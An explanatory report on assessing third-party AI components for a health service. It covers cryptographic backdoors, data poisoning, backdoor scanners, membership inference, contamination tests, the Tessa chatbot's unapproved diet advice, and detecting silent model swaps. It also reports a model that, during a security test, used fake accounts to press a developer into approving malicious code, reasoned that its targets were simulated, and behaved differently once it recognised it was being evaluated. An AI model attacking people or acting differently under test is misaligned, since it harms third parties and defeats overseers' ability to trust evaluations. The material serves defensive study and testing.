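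The proof is about classifiers, which pick from a fixed set of answers, but the idea also applies to any program that could contain such a check. A patient's free text could easily contain a signature. So no amount of testing can rule out sabotage by the supplier of the health service's general assistant. This doesn't make sabotage likely, and the service has to use other evidence to judge how likely it is.

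### When inspecting the weights also fails

An inspector who could read the loan program might notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it, but still could not produce an input that passes it.

Their second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and training data. It works for a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. The supplier follows the training procedure but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. No efficient test can distinguish these numbers from properly drawn ones, assuming that certain problems about grids of points, called lattice problems, are as hard as cryptographers believe.

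Unlike the signature version, this construction lets anyone who sees one altered input work out the key and alter any other input. It also doesn't cover modern chatbots, whose makers start from random weights and then adjust the whole network many times. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive that process.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to any training method, including those for language models, if the supplier then obfuscates the network. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that it still runs correctly but nobody can read how it works. The proof requires a very strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary open-weight models, which their makers publish without such scrambling.

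*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels on training examples. If training can teach the model the rule for recognising triggers, a defender can learn the same rule by running the same training on as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. However, the defender needs the weights and a supply of known triggers, and getting those triggers may be the hardest part. The result also doesn't apply to a supplier who edits the weights or rigs the random numbers.

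Some defences don't require finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which can destroy a signature, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Further training is less promising, since they prove that a supplier can build a network that standard further training leaves unchanged.

For the booking bot, the health service's wrapper has a similar effect to noise, because a clinic, date or time leaves almost no room for a secret code. The general assistant has to receive free text, so the service can only restrict the assistant's permissions to limit what a trigger could make it do.

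### Traces that real triggers leave

Srivastava acknowledges that these theorems describe worst cases and don't imply that typical models have such triggers. The backdoors that researchers have planted in language models are often much easier to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs:

- The model's attention, the mechanism that determines which words most influence the next one, concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the message.
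- The model tends to reproduce parts of the examples that somebody used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
- An incomplete or misspelt trigger often works too.

Microsoft's scanner uses these signs to produce a ranked list of likely triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it identified 36 of 41 models with a planted trigger that produces a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on only 13. The scanner also offers no formal guarantee and works less well on triggers that produce varied replies.

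The scanner needs the model's files and doesn't work through an interface, so the health service couldn't run it on its rented assistant. The third sign is the most useful to outside testers. If a fragment of the trigger is enough to set off the behaviour, more inputs will do so, and testers are more likely to come across one by chance.

Triggers are harder to detect when they are a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world. The researchers let it generate 512 texts freely, hoping that it would reveal the trigger. Only one text was related, an ordinary question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have set off the hidden behaviour.

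In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the planted triggers included the user's location (such as Reykjavik), language and level of formality. A tester who varies these features would probably find such a trigger quickly, but would never find it by always writing informal English from the same office. Varying them also catches accidental faults, such as an assistant that performs worse in Arabic. The health service should therefore test each language, region and style that its patients use, even if it has no reason to suspect its supplier.

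### Whether access to the internals helps

Srivastava also offers a theorem about white-box access. It assumes a probe, a test that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether the trigger is active. The probe's quality γ is the share of trigger inputs it identifies plus the share of other inputs it correctly leaves alone, minus 1, so a perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one 0. To estimate the loss in real use to within an error r, with a probability of at most η of missing that target, it is enough to collect

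(18 / γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

samples of real use, and the same number of test samples. The trigger's rarity in testing doesn't appear in the formula, and the paper concludes that probing bypasses the limits on black-box testing.

That comparison isn't fair, because the white-box tester gets samples of real use and the black-box tester gets none. In the flu example, a fifth of real conversations contain the trigger, so 14 of them would give anyone a 95% chance of seeing it, with or without a probe. The white-box method also looks expensive. For a probe that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input, an error of 0.023 and 95% confidence, the formula calls for about 230,000 samples of each kind. A black-box tester who could judge the replies in a random sample of real conversations would need only about 3,500 for the same precision, by the same inequality that the proof uses. (The 230,000 is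 enough to guarantee the result, and fewer might do.)

The proof also has a gap, because it treats the estimate of the loss on trigger inputs as an average over all the test samples, when only the samples flagged by the probe contribute to it. If the trigger has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in testing, 230,000 test samples should contain only two or three trigger inputs. The theorem also assumes a probe of known quality, which somebody would have to build and check using examples of the trigger. The theorem is better evidence for the value of sampling real use than for that of inspecting the model's internals.

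Experiments are better evidence that internal access helps. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple probes could distinguish models about to carry out a planted behaviour from models behaving normally. Given one case of each, the probes ranked the pair correctly more than 99% of the time. Some needed no examples of the trigger.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, planted short trigger sequences that made two language models continue English text in French or German. Some internal features reliably became active when the trigger was present, which made them good detectors, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off other features did stop it. Finding a feature that detects a trigger therefore doesn't necessarily identify what causes the behaviour. Researchers planted the triggers in all these experiments, so good results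 don't show that the same tools would find an accidental trigger or one that a skilled attacker had tried to hide.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing can itself trigger a change in an advanced language model's behaviour if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

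A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to the effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with white-box tools reads each transcript from an automated audit, and another model scores how strongly the internal evidence links awareness of a test to something the audited model did. Scores of 6 or more out of 10 mean that the awareness shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

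The 43% can't be compared with the 96%, which comes from a different test and a looser standard. Neither figure can be compared with an earlier one in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which reports that in about 29% of transcripts an older model privately considered that it might be in a test. But Anthropic's four scores do show a rise on a single measure.

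The arithmetic of random testing holds only if test conversations are like real ones in every way that affects the reply. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, they are not alike, even if the tester copies the patients' questions exactly. In Srivastava's terms, the trigger is the absence of any sign of a test, which is normal in use but may be rare in testing. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure more precisely how the model behaves when tested.

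A model can recognise tests and still behave the same way in them as elsewhere, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. In that case, the model's awareness would not weaken the test evidence. But cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, or in which direction.

A model that recognises a test might behave better, or it might behave worse if it concludes that nobody real can be hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studies an incident from July 2026 in which Mythos 5 attacked real people unconnected to the task during an AISI security test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.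 In simulated reruns of the test, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated too.

Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so the attacks can't be dismissed as a misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects a test. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated.

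The health service's booking bot can't recognise a test in this sense, because it only follows a script. A capable general assistant might, especially if one language model plays all the test patients and writes tidier messages than people do. The service can't inspect the assistant's internal activity, but it can have nurses judge a random sample of real conversations in the same way as the test conversations. If the assistant fails clearly more often in real use, the tests are missing something, such as the effect of flu season or a change in the assistant's behaviour when it is being tested.

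Such a comparison comes after patients have received the answers, so the service should start with a few clinics and add others as the results come in. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise argues for staged release and live monitoring, with testing before release no longer the main form of control. Sampling real use still can't find a planted trigger that nobody has used yet.

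## What is lost when the training data are unknown

Someone who had the general assistant's training data could search them for planted documents, count how many were in Polish, or look for the exam questions that its supplier uses to advertise it. The health service can't do any of this. At least five safety claims depend on what the data contained:

1. The data did not include the test questions. A model that has memorised the answers to an exam can score well on it and do badly on new questions.
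2. The data covered the people and topics that the assistant will serve. Good answers to the tested questions are better evidence about untested ones if the model learned from plenty of similar material.
3. The model memorised no personal data. Testers can't ask about every person, so the surest way to rule out a leak is to know that the data held no private records.
4. Nobody poisoned a source, which means planting documents in the data to change how the model behaves.
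5. The data left out outdated advice. A model learns from a withdrawn leaflet just as it does from a current one.

The last claim also applies to advice that was never right. In *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues warn that a model trained on huge general collections may have absorbed claims such as "alkaline diet is a cure for cancer". They also question how much further training on medical material such a model needs to be fit for health care.

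### Whether the test questions were in the data

Contamination is the presence of test questions in the training data. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to detect it from the order of the questions. If the order of a test set is arbitrary, a model that never trained on it should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other. A model that trained on the published file may have memorised the order along with the questions, and would then assign that order a higher probability.

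The tester asks how probable the model finds the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions m times and asks again. If k of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, then

p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the original, p is 0.01, so an uncontaminated model would produce this result only one time in 100. A faster version of the test splits the file into about 50 pieces, compares each piece with the average of its own shuffles, and combines the results.

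To evaluate a method for detecting test sets in training data, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data to which they had added ten test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. They also applied the method to four public models and found little sign of contamination.

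Checking for contamination by the order of a test set's questions works only for word-for-word copies and only if that order is arbitrary. MMLU, a popular exam for language models, consists of 57 tests, and this method flagged 14 of them as contaminated in models that could not have trained on them. This is a reason for caution about *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which compared models across languages, used the same method, and reported that three small open models were contaminated with several multilingual test sets.

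The method needs the model's probabilities, so it is a grey-box method despite the "black box" in the paper's title. It can't be used on the health service's assistant, which returns only text. But contamination mostly affects the supplier's advertised scores. The service's own test questions come from a private log, so they can't be in the training data unless they have leaked or the supplier trains on its customers' messages.

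### Whether a particular text was in the data

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a given text was in a model's training data. Most methods rely on the tendency of models to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. The method gives each text a score, and the tester treats a score above a threshold as a sign of membership. Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

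Many published methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data looked good until *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compared them with methods that don't use the model. A common test set, WikiMIA, took its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-training texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. The best published attack identified 43% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Checking whether every date in a text fell before 2023 identified 52% at the same false alarm rate, and a classifier based on which words appeared identified 95%.

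In this way, Das and colleagues beat the best reported results on all eight test sets they examined. Even a one-month gap was detectable. Research papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a certain conference's label. The attacks may still work, but we can't tell from their published scores whether they detect membership or a text's age.

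Later studies removed that flaw, and the scores fell. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest known attacks, which requires training many comparison models. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An integrator could hardly copy the method, because training the comparison models would require data like the supplier's.

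In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose makers publish all the training data. They matched texts inside and outside the data for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality, until a classifier that did not use the model could tell the two groups apart no better than chance. They then tried 18 detection methods. Two reached the best AUC, 0.68, and one of those was among the oldest and simplest. Without the matching, scores changed by as much as 0.42, some up and some down.

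The one exception was GSM8K, a published collection of school maths problems, on which the better methods averaged 0.88. They scored only 0.57 on ordinary web pages about maths, so the subject does not explain the result. Membership inference may therefore be more useful for detecting contamination by some published test sets than for finding out whether a model trained on a particular leaflet or web page. It is not known whether medical exam questions would give similar results to GSM8K.

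Most of these methods also need probabilities. As Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, point out, a rented model typically returns only text. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, get round this by estimating the probabilities:

1. They give the model the beginning of a text and ask for the next word, several times over. The more often the reply is close to the real next word, the more probable the model evidently finds it.
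2. They repeat this for each word of the text.
3. They do it all again with other texts placed in front, first some known to be outside the training data and then some known to be in it. The two kinds of opening affect texts from the training data and other texts differently, which makes them easier to separate.

On 240 short extracts, the AUC was 0.91 for OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. With ten samples for each word, a 32-word extract takes nearly 1,000 requests.

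The extracts came from WikiMIA-25, a successor to WikiMIA. If it also divides texts by date, Das and colleagues' objection applies here. A model may predict the text of an article about an old event well because it trained on other accounts of the event, not on that article.

The method also requires sample texts whose status the tester already knows, and an integrator who knows nothing about the training data may have none. In trials on an older open model, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.49 when six of the 14 sample texts had the wrong label. With artificial samples, the AUC was 0.75.

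Another approach that needs only text is to quiz the model. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns each text into multiple-choice questions and uses the model's answers to infer whether the text was in its training data. It reports an average AUC of 0.873 on six older models. Shi and colleagues did not test this quiz, but an earlier one had an average AUC of 0.49 on their matched texts, so the 0.873 result needs to be repeated under similar controls.

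Even the best of these results would mislead the health service if few of the texts it checked were in the training data. Niu and colleagues' method identified 67% of the training texts for GPT-5-Chat at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of texts outside the training data. If one in 100 of the service's leaflets were in the training data, only about 12% of the flagged leaflets would be correctly flagged.

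### Getting a model to repeat what it memorised

Extraction is a more direct test, in which the tester gives the model the start of a text, or asks for a particular detail, and checks whether the reply matches the original. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that tests language models with only black-box access. One of its tests asks for the email addresses of people in a public archive from Enron, a former American energy company. Another gives the model text from European Court of Human Rights cases with a name, date or place missing, and checks whether the model supplies it.

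None of the 16 models listed gave a correct Enron address when given no examples. When given five examples of names with their addresses, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right in about a quarter of cases, GPT-4o in none, and a small open model in 53%.

A correct address doesn't prove that the model memorised it, because company addresses tend to follow a pattern, and a model that has seen a few can often guess another. The small model's high score is consistent with guessing, since larger models generally memorise more. The missing places in court cases may also be guessable from the rest of the text.

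A test for memorised training data is more convincing when the target is something nobody could guess. If a model completes a patient's letter with the correct ten-digit record number, and the number appears nowhere in the prompt, a lucky guess is implausible. But to run the test, the health service would have to send part of a real patient's letter to an outside supplier, which may itself breach the patient's privacy.

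Failing to extract anything is much weaker evidence, because a different opening might have worked, or the model may hold the information but refuse to give it. In another aiXamine test, Gemini 2.0 Flash withheld sensitive details in 24% of cases by default and in 91% when instructed to follow a strict privacy policy. The instruction changed the replies but not the training data. The health service can use such instructions to make leaks less likely, but it can't treat a refusal as proof that the model holds no sensitive information.

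### Estimating how old the advice is

The knowledge cut-off is the date after which a model's training data contain nothing new. A tester can estimate it by asking the model questions about events from each month, with web search turned off, and finding the month in which its accuracy drops to the level of guessing. The events must be unpredictable, because a model could correctly guess who won an election with one serious candidate even if its training data didn't include the result.

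An estimate of a chatbot's training cut-off based on what it knows is often too early. People go on writing about an event for years, so the training data contain relatively little about the last months before the cut-off. A model may also have a later cut-off for news than for medicine, and further training can add recent facts on a few subjects.

A model with a recent training cut-off can still give outdated advice. Suppose the rules on driving after a certain operation changed in 2024, after staying the same for 15 years. A model trained on pages collected in 2026 has probably learned from many more statements of the old rule than of the new one. The health service would do better to have pharmacists and nurses list every piece of advice that has changed in the past ten years, and ask the assistant about each. Where the assistant gives the old answer, the service can supply it with the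 current guidance along with the patient's question, or send the question elsewhere. The list will omit any change the staff have forgotten.

### How few documents can poison a model

Researchers used to describe poisoning in terms of the share of the training data an attacker controls, such as 0.1%. On that view, larger models are harder to poison because they are trained on more data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

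*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that view. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens of data per parameter, a standard ratio, so the larger models also had far more clean data. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data.

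Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably garbled text.

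The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was more than 200 at every model size. At the standard ratio, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data.

The same pattern appeared in other experiments. One made an existing open model switch from English to German after a trigger. Others poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it complied with them after a trigger. In those experiments, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of harmless examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

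These experiments have limits that matter to an integrator. The largest model was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trigger planted in the first stage survives the later safety training that a commercial model gets. More training on clean data gradually weakened the language switch. The planted behaviours were simple and easy to recognise, so nobody can infer from them how many documents it would take to make a model give a wrong dose for one medicine.

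Even so, the health service can no longer assume that a few malicious pages would have no effect among billions of good ones. One person could publish 250 web pages, although the attacker would also have to get them into the supplier's training data. An honest, careful supplier could therefore sell a poisoned model without knowing it.

The health service can test for one kind of poisoning without the source code or training data. To harm many patients, an attacker would need a trigger that patients type anyway, such as the name of a medicine or an illness, and the service can test those names one by one. A secret phrase is much harder to find, but it has no effect until somebody enters it or the assistant reads it in a document.

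### Inputs unlike anything in the data

Deniz and colleagues explain why it is hard to test how a model copes with unfamiliar inputs when its training data are unknown. The test needs material unlike anything the model trained on, and testers who don't have the data must guess what that would be. Web-scale collections are so varied that it is hard to say what they leave out, and an input unlike anything in one model's training data may be common in another's.

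One platform rewrites short film reviews in other styles, including those of Shakespeare, the Bible and tweets, and asks a model whether each review is positive. But the training data of nearly every large model probably include Shakespeare and the Bible. GPT-4o's score of 87% is therefore evidence that it copes with changes of style, but little evidence of how it copes with unfamiliar text.

The other is a test for backdoors, which poisoning can create. Deniz and colleagues explain that detection generally relies either on unusual internal activity or on comparison with data or models known to be clean or compromised. A tester who sees only the replies has nothing to compare an odd answer with, and so can't tell whether a trigger or an ordinary quirk of wording caused it. None of the platform's eight groups of tests covers backdoors.

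The first problem affects the health service's claim about coverage. The service can still test each language and patient group directly, but it can't predict which ones the chatbot is likely to handle badly. If it knew the data contained almost no Polish medical text, it could do most of its testing in Polish.

### What a published data summary would restore

Some suppliers publish a summary of their training data, as EU law now requires many of them to do. Suppose the assistant's supplier published a good one, listing the data's main sources, languages and collection dates, and the filters applied to it.

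| Claim | What the summary could establish | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions were not in the data | Whether the supplier deliberately included a named test set | Whether ordinary web pages contained copies |
| The data covered the users and topics | The rough share of each language and type of source | How good the material was, and whether it covered particular illnesses |
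| The model memorised no personal data | Which sources were likely to contain it, and how the supplier filtered them | What the filters missed, and what the model can repeat |
| Nobody poisoned a source | Which sources outsiders could edit | Whether anyone planted documents |
| Outdated advice was left out | When the supplier collected the data | How much old advice the collection contained |

The summary would help most in assessing coverage and least in detecting poisoning. A list of sources rounded to two decimal places would have shown the poisoned documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model as 0.00%.

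A supplier could search its training data on a customer's behalf without publishing them. To check whether a text was in OLMo 2's training data, Shi and colleagues searched all of the data for every run of 13 consecutive tokens in the text, and treated the text as absent only if fewer than 20% of those runs turned up. The health service could submit the questions from an advertised medical exam and get back the share of each question that appears in the supplier's data.

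A text search of the training data would give much stronger evidence about contamination than anything the service can do from outside, though it would miss reworded questions. It could also find a named person's details or the exact wording of a withdrawn leaflet. It would not find poisoned documents unless the service already knew what phrase to look for. For one collection of mathematical proofs and code, Shi and colleagues found no candidate texts with so little overlap, so it is not always clear whether a text counts as being in the data.

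### The booking bot's missing records

The scripted booking bot has no training data, but the health service has lost the record of who wrote its replies and when. Medical-device engineers call a ready-made component with missing development records SOUP, short for software of unknown provenance. St John Lynch and colleagues also apply the term to pre-trained AI models, but argue that the usual SOUP rules don't adequately cover these models' risks.

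Suppose the bot tells everyone who books a blood test to eat nothing for 12 hours beforehand. A nurse may have approved that sentence last year, or the contractor may have copied it from a leaflet ten years ago. Without a record of where the replies came from, the service can't tell which are overdue for review, whether anyone qualified ever checked them, or whether a departing employee changed one. A reply may also include a former employee's phone number.

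Here the health service can replace much of what it has lost because, unlike the general assistant, this bot can be tested on every input the wrapper allows. The service can copy the bot to a test server with an empty appointments list and send it every combination of clinic, date and time. With 12 clinics, 365 dates and 20 times of day, that is 87,600 combinations, which a computer can send automatically. Many replies will differ only in the appointment details. Staff can then approve or correct each distinct reply and record their name and the date, and the wrapper can withhold any reply that isn't on the approved list.

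The reasons behind the script are harder to recover. If the bot never offers Thursday afternoons at one clinic, the rule may have been written for a doctor who retired years ago, or because the clinic has no emergency cover then. Testing would reveal the rule but not its purpose, so the service should keep the rule until somebody has asked the clinic about it.

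## Knowing whether the component has changed

In February 2022, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) began offering its website visitors Tessa, a chatbot with prewritten answers. It withdrew Tessa in May 2023, after the chatbot gave diet advice that nobody at NEDA had approved. By then, the program had changed since researchers tested it.

### The Tessa case

Researchers at several American universities built Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, a paper on its development, describes the chatbot as having an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as exercise, bingeing and media images. The introduction warned users that nobody was moderating it in real time and that the chatbot would say things that might seem off.

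The trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), studied women at high risk of an eating disorder. According to MDedge, 352 women used Tessa and 348 went on a waiting list, and their average age was 21. HMP Global Learning Network reported that after three and six months, concerns about weight and body image had dropped more among the women who used Tessa than among those on the waiting list. The trial measured the average effect of a scripted programme on women at risk, so it provided no evidence about answers written after it ended.

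The company Cass ran NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, free of charge. In 2022, Cass added what it called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to compose new replies. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa went on to recommend losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA announced on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots, that it had taken Tessa down.

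NEDA first told Cheddar News that somebody had hacked the chatbot, and that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said Cass had never told NEDA about the upgrade and NEDA would not have approved it. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. He also told The Wall Street Journal (*How a Chatbot Went Rogue*, 2023) that the generated answers drew only on authoritative sources and came with disclaimers.

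The two sides also disagree about an earlier complaint. In October 2022, Tessa told the head of another eating disorders association to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over a bag of chips. Rauws says this advice came from the script. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, says the team did not write it. A dated copy of every scripted reply would have shown whether the advice was in the script at the time.

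Even the original Tessa may not have been purely scripted. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* quotes a description of Tessa as including a "proprietary AI algorithm". It also gives an example in which a user wrote about hating their appearance and having no friends, and Tessa told them to keep recognising their great qualities.

Whatever the contract allowed, the trial tested only the version of Tessa that the women had used. The upgraded version kept the same name, web page and purpose, but the trial was no longer good evidence of what it might say. NEDA could have discovered the change without seeing any code, because a single reply outside the script proves that a scripted chatbot has changed. But it would have had to ask open questions like Maxwell's, since questions within the eight conversations might never have reached the new feature.

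### What a supplier can change

A supplier can replace a model without changing its name. In January 2026, Together AI, which hosts models for others, redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer one with twice as many parameters. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected the switch from outside and then found it in the company's public changelog. An integrator that never read the changelog would have kept receiving replies as usual.

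The supplier can also change a chatbot's standing instructions or filters without changing the model. On three occasions in 2025, altered instructions affected the replies of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these changes and a bad update for the third.

A third possibility is that the supplier has switched to a version of the same model that is cheaper to run. Quantization, for example, stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and usually changes the replies only slightly. A supplier can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, so most replies still come from the one the customer is paying for.

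Some changes are accidents that even the supplier doesn't notice, so customers can't rely on a promise to announce changes to learn about them. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded replies from its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Withdrawal of the service is the easiest change to notice because requests fail, as they did when Microsoft closed LUIS. But if the supplier redirects the old name to a successor, withdrawal looks the same as a new version.

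Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often hosted models change. Every hour, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a supplier serves a particular model) from ten suppliers and recorded the probabilities returned with the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability. The researchers asked four of the suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details.

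They found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they watched them for a combined 6.9 years only. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests, that is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or one every 2.3 years. They also set a high threshold to filter out small shifts, so the true number of changes is probably larger.

### Comparing two sets of replies

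A generative chatbot words its answers differently each time, so one new reply that differs from an old one doesn't show that the chatbot has changed. Turning off the deliberate randomness doesn't solve this. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several hosted copies of two open models with this randomness turned off, and the outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

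Detection therefore compares two sets of replies. Suppose the health service asks its general assistant the same question ten times in June and ten times in July. If July's replies differ from June's by more than replies within each month differ from one another, the assistant has probably changed. One common measure counts the positions at which two replies have the same word, and then calculates

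distance = average matches within June + average matches within July − 2 × average matches between June and July.

If two replies from the same month match at 12 positions on average, and a June reply and a July reply match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The distance should be close to 0 for an unchanged chatbot. Randomly regrouping the 20 replies, as in the test for contaminated exam questions, shows whether 6 is unusually large. If only 1% of the regroupings give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.01.

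The tester picks a threshold for the p-value, such as 0.05, and treats anything below it as a change. That threshold is also the false-alarm rate, because 5% of tests on an unchanged chatbot will give a p-value below 0.05. The detection rate is the share of real changes that the test catches.

### Tests that use a trusted copy

Most research on this problem is about whether a hosted model is the one its supplier advertises. The tester compares the hosted model with a trusted copy, such as published weights running on the tester's own computer.

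Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced the test described above in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten replies to each. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been quantized or watermarked (made to leave a hidden statistical pattern in their text). It detected every replacement of one model by another, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 hosted versions of Llama models from nine companies and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than $1.

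Cai and colleagues then considered suppliers that try to avoid detection. When only a fifth of the replies came from a quantized model, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the quantized version.

Simpler checks did worse. A classifier trained to distinguish a quantized model's text from the original's was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is fails if its hidden instructions tell it to give another name. Benchmark scores hardly changed; one large Llama model scored 78.2% on the MMLU exam before quantization and 77.8% after. A supplier could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model.

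*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder to recognise by asking the hosted model ordinary questions, each only once. For each of 100 questions, the researchers collected one reply from the hosted model and 100 from the trusted copy. They scored each reply by how low its words tended to fall on the trusted copy's list of likely next words, then ranked the hosted model's reply among the other 100. If the two models are the same, the ranks for the 100 questions should spread evenly from bottom to top. If the ranks bunch at one end, that suggests a different model.

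Zhu and colleagues averaged their detection rates over every level of mixing, from no substituted replies to all of them. The averages were 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions of three models but 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions. Hidden instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, at 86% to 90%.

Honest suppliers cause a different problem, because they run the same model with different settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tolerates this:

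1. Send 200 ordinary questions and collect one reply to each.
2. Use the trusted copy to calculate how surprising each reply is, compared with what that model would normally write. The score is z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.
3. Adjust the temperature assumed in the calculation until the scores average out to about zero. This removes differences in settings, which tend to shift all the replies together.
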